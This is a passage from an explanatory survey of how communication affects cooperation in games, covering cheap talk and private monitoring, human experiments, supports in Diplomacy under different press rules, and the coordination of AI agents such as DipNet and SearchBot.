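In other settings, players can't see each other's actions at all. A standard example is a group of firms that try to keep prices high but can each secretly offer discounts. A firm sees only its own sales, which also fluctuate for other reasons. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, point out that a firm with low sales may suspect a secret price cut while the others suspect nothing. If it retaliates, the others may think it cheated first. The firms can't coordinate a punishment because they disagree about whether anyone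 cheated.

Kandori and Matsushima showed that messages can resolve this confusion. They constructed equilibria in which players voluntarily report what they have observed, and proved folk theorems for such games. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, explained that players might not want to report a violation because doing so may set off a punishment that hurts them too. With three or more players, the group may be able to detect cheating without everyone's report, and Compte proved a version of the folk theorem for that case. Compte also found that two players can almost always get close to an efficient outcome, and that players can deter cheating with smaller losses if they delay their reports.

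These two papers show that messages are enough to support cooperation, but silent players might have managed it some other way. Awaya (2021), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives an example in which they can't. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the victim loses 1. The players discount the future at a rate of 5% per unit of time. Each of them receives private signals at random moments:

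| | Both cooperate | One defects |
|---|---|---|
| Signals each player receives, per unit of time | 0.2 | 0.205 |
| Mismatches, when only one player receives a signal | 0.01 | 0.1 |

A player who knows only their own signals can hardly notice a defection, because it raises the rate of those signals by just 2.5%. So if the players can't talk, the only equilibrium is for both to defect forever. But a defection makes mismatches between the players' signals ten times as common, which they can detect by comparing signals. If they can talk and can change their actions often enough, they can sustain at least about 89% of the payoff from full cooperation.

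The players also have a reason to report their signals honestly, even though nobody can verify the reports. When one player receives a signal, the other has usually received it too, about three times in four even while somebody is defecting. A lie would therefore make the reports less likely to match, and mismatches lead to punishment.

*Communication and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) extends the pair's 2016 result on secret price cuts to a broader class of games. It shows that without messages, players' payoffs stay within a limit that depends on how patient they are and how well they can monitor each other. Under certain conditions, cheap talk lets them exceed that limit and get nearly efficient payoffs.

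Very patient players, however, can do without messages. Sugaya proved that the folk theorem holds for almost all games of this kind without cheap talk, if each player can receive enough different signals. In the proof, the players divide the game into long phases. They use their actions at the start of each phase to tell one another whether they will be generous or harsh, and at the end to report what they saw. Much of the proof deals with misread messages, which can occur because the players observe one another's actions only through noisy signals.

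Awaya explains that the two results are compatible because Sugaya lets players become as patient as necessary, while Awaya holds their patience fixed. In Awaya's example, the proof that players can't cooperate without talking works only if the discount rate is above 3%. Sugaya's theorem shows only that suitable strategies exist. Sugaya's paper runs to 53 sections with its supplements, and players seem unlikely to settle on such an elaborate code without discussing it first.

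This hidden-action theory doesn't apply directly to Diplomacy, where orders are public. It matters more for firms and for any agents that see only the results of each other's work.

### Planning for a team that can't talk

Agents that share a goal have no reason to betray each other, but silence can still cause trouble if they see different things. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, mention two robots that push a box together, each with only its own sensors. If a designer plans for both robots in advance, each robot's plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations it might make.

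If the robots share everything they observe, the designer can start from the last step and work backward, choosing the best pair of actions for each shared history separately. This doesn't work without messages, because each robot's best action depends on what the other would do after each thing it might have seen.

Bernstein and colleagues proved how hard this can get with a tiling puzzle. The puzzle has a square floor, several types of tile, and rules about which types can lie next to each other. Each agent sees one randomly chosen square of the floor and names a tile for it without knowing the other agent's square. The team loses a point if the answers break the rules, for instance if the agents name different tiles for the same square or clashing tiles for adjacent ones.

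The agents can be sure of never losing only if they agree beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole floor. On a floor 1,024 squares wide, 40 coin flips are enough to pick the two squares, so a problem with a short description can require a plan for more than a million squares. If the agents could tell each other their squares, they would only need to find two tiles that fit.

The proof shows that planning for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This limit applies to exact solutions in the worst case, and designers can still look for approximate ones.

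*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) adds messages to this model. It assumes that messages are free, arrive instantly and without errors, and can include everything an agent observes. Under these conditions no policy beats reporting everything, because teammates can always ignore the extra information. All the agents then have the same information, so planning for the team is the same problem as planning for a single agent that chooses everyone's actions.

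How much this helps depends on what the agents can see:

| What the agents see | Planning without messages | Planning with free, complete messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees the whole situation | P-complete | P-complete |
| They see the whole situation only by combining observations | NEXP-complete (three or more agents) | P-complete |
| They see only part of it even together | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
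| They see nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Computers can solve P-complete problems in polynomial time. Most researchers believe this is impossible for NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. Messages make no difference in the top and bottom rows because the agents have no useful observations to share. Diplomacy would belong in the top row, but its difficulties come from conflicting goals and secret plans, which this model leaves out.

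Pynadath and Tambe classify a team as having no communication if its members send no explicit messages, but they note that the members may still signal through their actions. If two robots are pushing a box, one could nudge it twice to warn the other of an obstacle. The designer would then have to judge each push both by how it moves the box and by what the other robot could learn from it.

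## People playing with and without messages

Game theorists can work out when a message should matter, but people often don't play the way the models assume. To see how people do play, economists have paid volunteers to play small games with and without messages. There are also records of more than 150,000 Diplomacy games played under different press rules.

### One speaker or two

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, tested the game in which Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together but prefer different venues. Some pairs played in silence. In others, one or both players could first announce a plan, which didn't bind them. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, then compared one-way and two-way messages in games where both players prefer the same equilibrium, as in the stag hunt. Crawford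 gives success rates for both games, taking the stag hunt figures from a 1994 chapter by the same team:

| Who could announce a plan | Battle of the Sexes: players met | Stag hunt: both chose stag |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% | Almost 0% |
| One player | 95% | 53% |
| Both players, once | 55% | 90% |
| Both players, three times | 63% | – |

In the Battle of the Sexes, when only one player could send a message, that player almost always got their favorite venue. Crawford considers the results for this game very close to the predictions of Farrell's analysis. A more recent survey, Agranov's *Communication in Games*, puts the coordination rate without messages at 48% instead of 41%, in which case a single round of two-way messages raised it by only seven percentage points.

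In the stag hunt, each player only needs to know that the other won't choose the safe option. If only one player can send messages, that player gets no such reassurance. Later experiments don't all favor two-way messages, however. Agranov finds that one-way messages work very well across several stag hunt studies, while the results for two-way messages vary more.

These experiments also bear on Aumann's objection to promises in the stag hunt, which applies only if a rabbit hunter gains when the other player hunts stag. In the game that Cooper and colleagues used, a rabbit hunter earned the same whatever the partner did. Clark, Kay and Sefton, whose experiment Crawford describes, repeated the test with a game in which a rabbit hunter did gain. Players announced "stag" just as often, but their partners were much less likely to believe them. People therefore seem to notice the problem Aumann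 described, even if messages still have some effect.

Talk also helps less when only one player stands to gain. Agranov found in an experiment that messages had little effect in a stag hunt where only one player benefited from switching from rabbits to stag.

In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) tested larger groups, with 252 people in groups of nine. In one game, each player chose an effort from 1 to 7, and everyone's pay depended on the lowest effort in the group. If all nine chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if all chose 1, each earned $0.70. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Silent groups typically fail to reach the best outcome in games like this. In some groups, each player could send a number before each round, and everyone saw how many players had sent each number. These messages helped the groups coordinate on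 the highest effort, even though the players didn't all send the same number.

Silent players can do just as well if somebody outside the game suggests what to do. Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio with three equally good and fair equilibria, like Susan and Roberto's three good restaurants. Without help, players coordinated 40% of the time. When the experimenters publicly suggested one of the three, the rate rose to 98%, although nobody had to follow the suggestion. When the suggested equilibrium was unfair or inefficient, players were far less willing to follow the suggestion and coordinated only 16% to 25% of the time.

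### Words and past actions

Silent players can still judge one another by what they have done before. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared this kind of evidence with messages in three games:

| Points | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 70 each | Cooperator 10, defector 80 | 40 each |
| Stag hunt | 70 each | Cooperator 10, defector 55 | 55 each |
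| Chicken | 70 each | Cooperator 50, defector 80 | 40 each |

In the stag hunt, cooperating means hunting stag. In Chicken, each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, so the players are in equilibrium when exactly one of them backs down.

Duffy and Feltovich ran 13 sessions of 20 people each, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. People played ten rounds of a game, each with a new partner, and each point gave them a 1% chance of winning a dollar. In some sessions, one player in each pair sent a message naming the action they intended to take. In others, one player saw what their partner had done in the previous round. In the control sessions, players knew nothing about their partners.

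| | No information | Message | Partner's last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | 22.2% | 40.0% | 40.4% |
| Stag hunt: cooperation | 60.7% | 83.5% | 75.7% |
| Stag hunt: both chose the same | 51.3% | 84.0% | 66.7% |
| Chicken: cooperation | 53.7% | 56.4% | 63.4% |
| Chicken: exactly one backed down | 47.5% | 53.2% | 43.8% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, exchanging messages and seeing a partner's past actions each nearly doubled cooperation. About half of the players who promised to cooperate did so, as did about half of those who received such a promise. Players who saw that their partner had cooperated in the previous round cooperated 60% of the time, compared with 21% for those who saw a defection. Self-interested players should have ignored both messages and past actions, especially as they never met the same partner twice in a game.

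Messages helped most in the stag hunt. With these payoffs, a player should hunt stag only if at least 75% sure that the partner will do the same. In the control sessions, so few people hunted stag that choosing it earned about 46 points on average, while hunting rabbits earned a certain 55. But senders who announced "stag" followed through 92% of the time, so hunting stag was worth about 65 points to anyone who received that message.

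Messages also helped players match each other's choices, beyond making more of them hunt stag. With messages, 83.5% of players hunted stag. If they had chosen independently, 72% of pairs would have matched (0.835² + 0.165²), but 84% did. For players who saw a past action, the same calculation gives 63%, only slightly below the actual 67%.

In Chicken, players who saw past actions cooperated more but were no better at having exactly one of them back down. They still earned more in total, because mutual cooperation pays 140 points between them and the equilibria pay only 130. Senders had more reason to mislead their partners in this game, and their messages matched what they did next only 54% of the time:

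| How often the signal matched the next action | Message | Last action |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 89% | 80% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 63% | 72% |
| Chicken | 54% | 67% |

Past actions predicted later ones partly because people behave consistently even when they aren't trying to signal. In the control sessions, where nobody could see their record, people who had just cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated again 37% of the time, while those who had just defected cooperated 16% of the time.

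Most of the differences between messages and past actions in this experiment are too small to rule out chance. Players in a session influence one another, so the number of independent observations is closer to the number of sessions than to the number of players. The stag hunt results come from only nine sessions.

A no-press game resembles the sessions with visible past actions more than the control sessions, because Diplomacy players see every order after the turn. Comparing talk with no information therefore overstates the harm of a no-press rule. Players with full press see both the orders and the messages. In *Words, Deeds and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich gave players both messages and past actions, and found that the combination improved outcomes when the two agreed but worsened them when they conflicted.

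Two other experiments suggest that messages can do little for cooperation or even reduce it. Bracht and Feltovich studied a trust game, in which an investor decides whether to hand money to someone who may keep the proceeds. Investors who saw the other player's previous decision cooperated much more, while messages had little effect. Wilson and Sell, whose work Duffy and Feltovich describe, had groups contribute repeatedly to a shared project. Cooperation fell when groups could only exchange messages or only see past contributions, and when they could do both it was about the same as when they could do neither.

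### What kind of talk people lose

In most experiments on social dilemmas, meaning the prisoner's dilemma and similar games for larger groups, however, people cooperate more when they can communicate. Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average person who could talk would be more cooperative than 84% of those who couldn't. Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of 35 years of experiments also found a significant increase.

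In Balliet's data, face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by 1.21 standard deviations, while written messages raised it by only 0.46. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could write would cooperate more than 68% of silent people do. Communication had a larger effect in bigger groups, and it made no detectable difference whether people talked before a repeated game or during it.

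In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) tested three explanations for why meeting in person helps so much: people may feel closer to each other, judge how cooperative the other person is, or feel bound by promises. Face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and the researchers attributed about 74% of this, or 41 points, to people judging their partners and acting accordingly.

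Written messages also work better when people can write whatever they want. Agranov reports that in social dilemmas, messages that only name an intended action have little or no effect. One example Agranov cites is the published version of Duffy and Feltovich's prisoner's dilemma experiment, but this is hard to reconcile with the rise from 22% to 40% in their 2000 draft. A better example, also from Agranov, is a study by Palfrey and colleagues of groups that needed enough contributions to fund a shared project. It found that unrestricted chat made the groups more efficient, but standard messages about intentions or costs did not.

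A player whose messages can only name an action can't say what will happen after a betrayal or ask what went wrong. So a no-press rule should hurt players more when it replaces open conversation than when it replaces a short list of permitted messages. Programs and online Diplomacy players write to each other, so Balliet's figure for written messages is the more relevant one for them.

### Supports in human Diplomacy games

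Paquette and colleagues used their collection of human games to see how often Diplomacy players help one another under each press rule. They counted cross-power supports, in which one player's unit supports another player's unit, and calculated two ratios:

- cross-power supports as a share of all supports
- effective cross-power supports as a share of all cross-power supports

A cross-power support is effective if the attack or defense would have failed without it. Suppose Germany supports a French attack on Belgium, where a lone English unit is holding. France wins by two to one and would have bounced without Germany's help, so the support is effective. If Belgium is empty and nobody else moves there, France gets in anyway and the support isn't effective. Germany's support is also ineffective if France orders a different move.

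Multiplying the two ratios gives the needed cross-power supports as a share of all supports:

| Rule | Games in the collection | Supports given to another power | Share of those that were needed | Needed cross-power supports, as a share of all supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No press | 33,279 | 14.7% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Public press | 1,290 | 11.8% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Full press | 105,266 | 14.4% | 23.6% | 3.4% |

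Silent players support other powers about as often as players with private messages (full press) do, but that support is needed only about a third as often. Of every 1,000 supports silent players give, 147 go to other powers, and about 11 of those are needed. With full press, 144 go to other powers, and about 34 of those are needed.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that Paquette and colleagues added up the supports from all games before calculating each ratio. They don't say whether they did this for the human games, and averaging the ratios game by game could give a different answer. For example, two games might have 100 supports each. In the first, 20 supports go to other powers and 10 of those are needed. In the second, 2 go to other powers and neither is needed. Needed cross-power supports are 5% of the total, but multiplying the average ratios (11% and 25%) gives 2.75%.

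Paquette and colleagues conclude that people cooperate more effectively when they can communicate. This fits the stag hunt results, where messages helped players match their choices. But nobody randomly assigned the Diplomacy players to a press rule. If beginners prefer silent games, part of the gap may reflect poor tactics, and if experts prefer them, silence may hinder cooperation more than the table suggests. Comparing the same people under both rules would help separate the effect of skill from the effect of silence, but Paquette and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

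Silent players may also give more defensive supports, which are easier to get right without talking. Many of these turn out to be unnecessary because nobody attacks, but they are still sensible precautions. The ratios combine attack and defense, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from precautions and how much from wrong guesses.

Other supports are signals. If Italy supports Trieste to show goodwill and nobody attacks, the order counts as unneeded but may still have served its purpose. Suppose the supports that silent players meant as practical help were needed as often as those in full-press games. Then only about 48 (11.3 divided by 0.236) of the 147 cross-power supports would have been practical help, and the other 99 would have been gestures. Silent players would then be trying to help much less often, but they wouldn't be worse at fitting their help to their neighbors' plans.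 Either way, needed help would be about a third as common as under full press.

The public-press games suggest that privacy matters too. Players' cross-power supports were needed only about half as often in these games as in games with private messages, even though public announcements should let players match their orders just as easily. One possible reason is that the victim of a joint attack also reads the announcement. Players may also say less when everyone can read their messages. The collection doesn't include the messages and has relatively few public-press games, so it can't show which explanation is right.

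## Diplomacy agents that imitate people and search

Paquette and colleagues also used the human games they collected to train their own agent, DipNet (2019). Two groups built on it in 2020, Anthony and colleagues and Gray and colleagues. Gray's agent, SearchBot, was the first to play silent Diplomacy convincingly at a human level. Newer agents have since surpassed all of these. When Bakhtin and colleagues tested a range of agents against a common pool in 2022, the two from 2020 scored 7% and 9%, while the newest scored up to 29%. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned for the silent game and tested against Cicero, an agent that Meta built in 2022. But the older agents are simple enough that we can see where their coordination came from.

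### DipNet

Each turn, DipNet reads the current board and the orders from the last turn in which units moved. The board shows where each unit is and who owns each unit and supply center. The orders are evidence of who is allied with whom. If a unit in Marseille supported a unit moving from Paris to Burgundy, DipNet's input lists the owners of those two units as friends and any power that held Burgundy as their opponent. Paquette and colleagues found that one turn of orders was enough to infer the current relationships.

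A neural network then repeatedly passes information between neighboring provinces, so that a threat in one region can affect orders in another. DipNet chooses orders one unit at a time, taking into account those it has already chosen, so its own units can work together. It can't see what orders the other players are giving their units that turn.

DipNet was trained to predict the orders that people gave. On games held back from training, it predicted 61.3% of orders correctly when given the player's actual orders for earlier units in the sequence. When it used its own predictions for those units instead, its accuracy fell to 47.5%. It predicted a power's complete set of orders correctly 23.5% of the time. Most of the training games were full-press games without their messages, so DipNet often learned from negotiated orders without access to the negotiation.

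Paquette and colleagues tested it against four programs. One chose legal orders at random. GreedyBot grabbed nearby centers and couldn't support attacks. Dumbbot ranked orders by the value of each province. Albert, the strongest program until then, estimated whether orders would succeed and kept track of trust and alliances, even without messages.

| Other program | One DipNet against six copies: DipNet won | One copy against six DipNets: the copy won |
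|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 0% |
| GreedyBot | 97.8% | 0% |
| Dumbbot | 74.8% | 0% |
| Albert | 28.9% | 5.8% |

DipNet's 28.9% against Albert is twice the one-in-seven baseline, though Albert's copies still eliminated it in 23.1% of games.

### How self-play changed the supports

Paquette and colleagues then trained a second version by letting DipNet play against copies of itself. It earned points for capturing centers and for the final result, and adjusted its play to earn more. The two versions ended up with similar ratings, but they supported other powers differently:

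| Players in silent games | Supports given to another power | Share of those that were needed | Needed cross-power supports per 1,000 supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11.3 |
| DipNet | 7.4% | 10.2% | 7.5 |
| DipNet without the last orders | 7.3% | 7.5% | 5.5 |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 4.8 |

The last column is approximate because it multiplies the two ratios. DipNet supported other powers half as often as people did, but its supports were needed slightly more often. A version that saw only the board, without the last orders, gave about as many cross-power supports, but fewer were needed. It predicted human orders almost as well as the full version (60.3% against 61.3%), so the last orders seem to matter most when an agent is trying to help another power.

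After self-play, DipNet supported others more often, but needed supports fell by about a third. Paquette and colleagues conclude that DipNet learned from people how to coordinate supports and lost some of this ability in self-play. They compare this with earlier findings that simple trial-and-error learners fail to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The support figures alone are weak evidence for this, because an unneeded support can also be a gesture or a precaution. Anthony and colleagues instead counted a support as successful if the other power gave the matching order. An agent trained with the same learning method supported others less often than the imitation agent, but its supports succeeded more often.

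After this kind of training, fewer pairs of powers close enough to attack each other were at peace, and whether two powers fought on one turn was a weaker predictor of whether they would fight on the next. So self-play seems to have made alliances rarer and less stable, even though it may not have made the agents worse at matching their supports.

### Sampled best response

Anthony and colleagues wanted self-play to improve an agent more reliably. Their method relies on best responses. A best response is the strategy that scores highest if everyone else's strategy stays fixed. Nobody can calculate one exactly in Diplomacy, where the players have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders on a turn. Sampled best response is an approximation that looks only one turn ahead. For France, it works like this:

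1. Draw a few sets of orders for the other six powers from a model of how they play.
2. Draw some candidate sets of orders for France from a model of sensible play.
3. Combine each candidate with each set of opponents' orders, work out the resulting position under the rules, and let a neural network estimate France's final score from there.
4. Average the estimates for each candidate and play the one with the highest average.

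Here is an invented example with two candidates. France orders Paris to Burgundy either way, but Marseille can support the attack or move elsewhere. Germany can send Munich to Burgundy or somewhere else. These are France's estimated scores:

| | Munich to Burgundy | Munich elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported attack** | 20 | 16 |
| **Unsupported attack** | 12 | 22 |

If France samples two German orders and gets one of each, the supported attack averages 18 and the unsupported one 17, so France supports the attack. If Munich goes elsewhere in both samples, the unsupported attack scores higher, 22 to 16.

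France has too many possible sets of orders to check them all, so it samples some as candidates. It can't choose a set it never sampled, which limits how good its choice can be. France also samples its opponents' orders, because the value of an attack depends on what they do. It tests every candidate against the same sampled opponents' orders, so that none looks better just because it faced easier ones.

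The randomness also makes sampled best responses harder for opponents to predict than exact ones, which are usually a single fixed action. In Colonel Blotto, a simpler game in which players divide coins among several fields, repeatedly taking exact best responses made no progress, but the same procedure worked much better with sampling.

In Diplomacy, the agents started from a network that imitated people. They played games using sampled best response, with two samples of the opponents' orders and 16 candidates, and trained new networks to imitate the improved play. Then they repeated the process. The best version responded to a mixture of all its earlier networks, not just the latest one. It averaged 19.4% against six DipNets, while one DipNet averaged only 0.8% against six copies of it. (These are not sum-of-squares scores.)

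The source of the candidates mattered a great deal:

| Source of France's candidates | Average against six DipNets | Average against six self-play agents |
|---|---|---|
| The human-imitation network | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Half imitation, half latest network | 21.4% | 15.5% |
| The latest network only | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Agents that drew candidates only from their own latest network did no better against DipNet than another DipNet would have. Anthony and colleagues suggest that human-style candidates kept an agent's play close to DipNet's, which helped it when its neighbors were DipNet agents. If so, an agent that can't talk has good reason to play in a way its neighbors are used to.

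Training also changed how the agents helped each other. They gave less support to units staying in place and more to other powers' attacks, which are harder to support without messages. Fewer neighbors were at peace, but relationships between neighbors were about as stable as before.

An opponent who knew the agents' strategy could still exploit them easily. Anthony and colleagues tested this by running sampled best response against the finished agents. The strongest exploiters won 48% of the time against six copies of an agent, and that rate hardly changed during training. Exploiters limited to a few samples of the agent's play did become less successful.

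### Regret matching

With sampled best response, France treats Germany's likely orders as given. But if France always supports the attack, Germany may learn to send Munich elsewhere, and then France would rather use Marseille for something else. SearchBot uses regret matching to let all the players adjust to one another.

Nebel and Mattmüller, in *Game Theory*, describe the basic procedure. After each practice round, a player asks how much more each alternative would have earned. The player adds up these regrets over time and chooses each action with a probability proportional to its positive total. Gray and colleagues use this update:

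new regret = old regret + score of the action − average score under the current probabilities

Suppose that France and Germany split 30 points between them in the Burgundy example, and both start by choosing at random. In the first round, Munich goes to Burgundy. A supported attack would earn France 20 points and an unsupported one 12, for an average of 16. France's regrets are therefore +4 and −4, so it supports the attack for certain in the next round.

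In that round Munich goes elsewhere. France gets 16 but could have had 22, so it adds 6 to its regret for the unsupported attack:

| Round | Chance that France supports the attack | Munich's order | Regret for supported attack | Regret for unsupported attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Burgundy | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 1 | Elsewhere | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | Elsewhere | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 1/4 | | | |

Germany updates its regrets in the same way. Over many rounds, the average strategies approach an equilibrium in which France supports the attack 5/7 of the time and the army in Munich moves to Burgundy 3/7 of the time.

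This guarantee holds for two players with opposed interests. With seven players, regret matching guarantees only that no player would have done better on average by playing the same action in every round. Its success in poker was therefore weak evidence that it would work in Diplomacy, where players need allies.

### SearchBot's one-turn search

SearchBot starts from an imitation network that Gray and colleagues call the blueprint. They trained it on 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. The network's input included whether each game allowed messages. Another part of the network estimates each power's final score.

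On each turn, SearchBot uses the blueprint to list each power's most likely sets of orders, usually five per unit, so a power with four units gets 20. It then runs between 256 and 4,096 rounds of regret matching on these lists. To score a combination of orders, it simulates two or three more turns of movement in which everyone follows the blueprint, then estimates the final scores. It plays its own orders from the result. This takes between two and 20 minutes per turn.

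Search raised the score against six DipNets from 20.2% for the blueprint alone to 51.1% for SearchBot. Even with only two sets of orders per power to choose from, SearchBot did far better than the blueprint.

Because the blueprint accounts for the previous orders, SearchBot can partly consider how people will react to a friendly or hostile move. But it can't plan to build trust over several years, since its search covers only the current turn's orders and assumes ordinary human play afterwards.

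### SearchBot against people

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy and had an average score of 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. This is well above the average player's 14.3%. It won 16 games, drew 43 and lost 57, and ranked 17th among the site's 901 no-press players. Gray and colleagues fixed bugs and updated the model during the three months of play, so these results come from a series of slightly different agents.

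They also invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses in the agents. In each game, one of the two players faced six copies of the same agent. Moore and Fried played 35 games against each agent, with average scores of 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot.

The 5.7% came entirely from games as France, where the experts averaged 40%. They scored nothing in 30 games as the other six powers, even though they faced SearchBot last, after practicing against the weaker agents. This is strong evidence that SearchBot was hard to exploit, although the six copies' shared habits may have contributed to the result.

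Training a program to exploit SearchBot itself would have taken too much computation, so Gray and colleagues trained one against a faster, weaker imitation of it. The exploiter scored at least 42%, compared with at least 54% against the blueprint.

### How separate calculations fit together

Each copy of SearchBot runs its own regret matching with its own random numbers and doesn't share the result with the others. The copies could therefore fail to coordinate if a position has several equilibria. One copy might settle on an equilibrium in which France and Italy attack Germany together, while another settles on one in which they attack Austria.

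Gray and colleagues tested for this by running the calculation several times on the same positions and averaging the strategies. The average was about as close to equilibrium as the individual strategies were, whereas it would have been much further away if the runs had settled on incompatible equilibria. The test covered only SearchBot's simplified one-turn game, so it doesn't show that the copies would agree on a plan for the whole game.

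This is probably because all the copies start from the same model of human play. They consider the same orders for each power, expect the same reactions on later turns and use the same estimates of who is winning. The shared model works like a convention the players agreed on before the game, and a no-press rule doesn't remove it.

People don't run SearchBot's calculation, so when SearchBot plays with them, it depends on how well the blueprint has captured their habits. A human ally who expects support for Trieste may get it because many people in the training data gave that support in similar positions.

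### Cooperation or prediction?

A high score doesn't by itself show that an agent cooperates well. Gray and colleagues also built BRBot, which assumes that everyone else follows the blueprint and chooses the orders that do best against them. It makes no attempt to find an equilibrium:

| | Against six blueprint agents | Against six copies of the other search agent |
|---|---|---|
| BRBot | 69.3% | 11.1% |
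| SearchBot | 52.7% | 17.2% |

BRBot did better than SearchBot when it predicted the other players correctly, and worse when they were also searching. So an agent can score very well just by predicting its neighbors and taking advantage of them.

This can work against people too. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a later agent, also called BRBot, to respond to a model of human play. Its average score was 23% in 50 games with people, but two of the three experts who reviewed its games called its cooperation poor. The third saw some excellent signals but complained that it made friendly gestures toward everybody, so players couldn't tell whom it would help.

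Better networks also improved the score without any change to the search. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran the same kind of search as SearchBot with improved networks for predicting orders and estimating scores. In a mixed pool of agents, this version averaged a score of 31.3%, compared with 13.4% for the original SearchBot.

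But Jacob and colleagues found that the search predicted human orders less accurately than plain imitation did. They added a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. A mild penalty made the search more human-like and slightly stronger. With a larger penalty, the agent predicted human orders as accurately as plain imitation did and scored about 1.4 times as much.

SearchBot's own orders give some hints of cooperation. In a sample calculation for the first turn, Italy used its army in Venice to support Austria's fleet in Trieste 42% of the time, and chose the same orders with that army holding instead only 9% of the time. The support would almost never have affected the board, because the fleet left for Albania more than 99% of the time. The blueprint may have learned that people respond well to the gesture. But Italy also attacked Trieste about 36% of the time. This was also a single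 run, and small differences in estimated scores can produce large differences in these probabilities.

Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, commented on seven of SearchBot's games with people. In one, SearchBot, playing Russia, impressed him by appearing to signal an alliance with Turkey successfully. It later built a fleet in Sevastopol, on the Black Sea, which Goff thought warned Turkey of an attack. As Italy, it kept switching between attacking Austria and leaving it alone, and Goff gave it 3 out of 10. He gave it 10 out of 10 for a win as England, praising its tactics, its timing and its decision not to attack Russia when it had the chance.

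Goff was harshest about a game in which SearchBot, playing France, showed what he called "good tactics but terrible game awareness and strategy." Another power was close to winning, and France needed to help Italy and stop attacking Germany. It kept attacking Germany, and that power won.

The seven games were chosen because they were interesting, so Goff's marks don't measure SearchBot's average play. But Gray and colleagues noticed the same weakness. When one power was going to win unless the others combined, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. The researchers confirmed that in some of these positions, none of the orders on its list of likely ones could prevent the loss. Powers have more units late in the game, so a short list covers a smaller fraction of their options, and the training data has fewer examples of each position. The network also receives only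 the board and the most recent orders as input, which may be too little to predict how a neighbor will respond to being attacked.

Regret matching may add to the problem, because it compares each power's alternatives separately. If France and Germany are fighting, either may lose ground by stopping alone. Both might be better off if they stopped together, but the search can easily miss this unless the blueprint already makes a truce likely.

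## Whether agents trained apart can coordinate

SearchBot's copies can coordinate without talking because they all start from the same model of human play. Agents trained separately by different developers may have no such shared starting point. Each may know a good convention, but if the conventions differ and the agents can't talk, they can't ask each other which one to follow. AI researchers use the term "zero-shot coordination" for working together at a first meeting, without messages or practice.

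### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without knowing which the other has chosen. They each score 1 point if they pull the same lever from among the first nine, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers.

An agent that practices with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine better levers. It scores 1 point every time and has no reason to use the tenth. But nothing distinguishes the nine from one another, so a separately trained agent may have settled on any of them. Two such agents match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. If both had chosen the tenth lever, they would have scored 0.9 every time.

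The tenth lever, like the restaurant by the station where Susan and Roberto could meet, is worse than the alternatives but easy to single out. If the agents could talk and both saw the same row of levers, one could say "third from the left" and they would earn the full point. Without talking, they score 0.1 points less if both look for the lever that stands out, and 0.89 less if neither does.

### Cross-play as a test

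An agent's self-play score is what it earns with a copy of itself, and its cross-play score is what it earns with a separately trained partner. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formula for a two-player game, which tries both ways of assigning the roles:

cross-play score of A and B = ½ × (score with A in role 1 and B in role 2 + score with B in role 1 and A in role 2)

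Researchers average the cross-play score over many pairs of separately trained agents. If agents score much higher in self-play than in cross-play, they rely on conventions that outsiders don't know. In the lever game, agents trained the ordinary way score 1.0 in self-play and 0.11 in cross-play.

Researchers usually get separately trained agents by running the same program several times with different random numbers. Independent developers would write their own programs, so their agents might differ more. Wolski and colleagues checked this by training agents for Yokai, a cooperative game, with 22 variants of one program. They discarded 11 variants that played badly even with themselves. Among the rest, agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different variants averaged 4.85, so repeated runs were a good stand-in for different variants. But one team produced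 all the variants and tested only one training method on one game.

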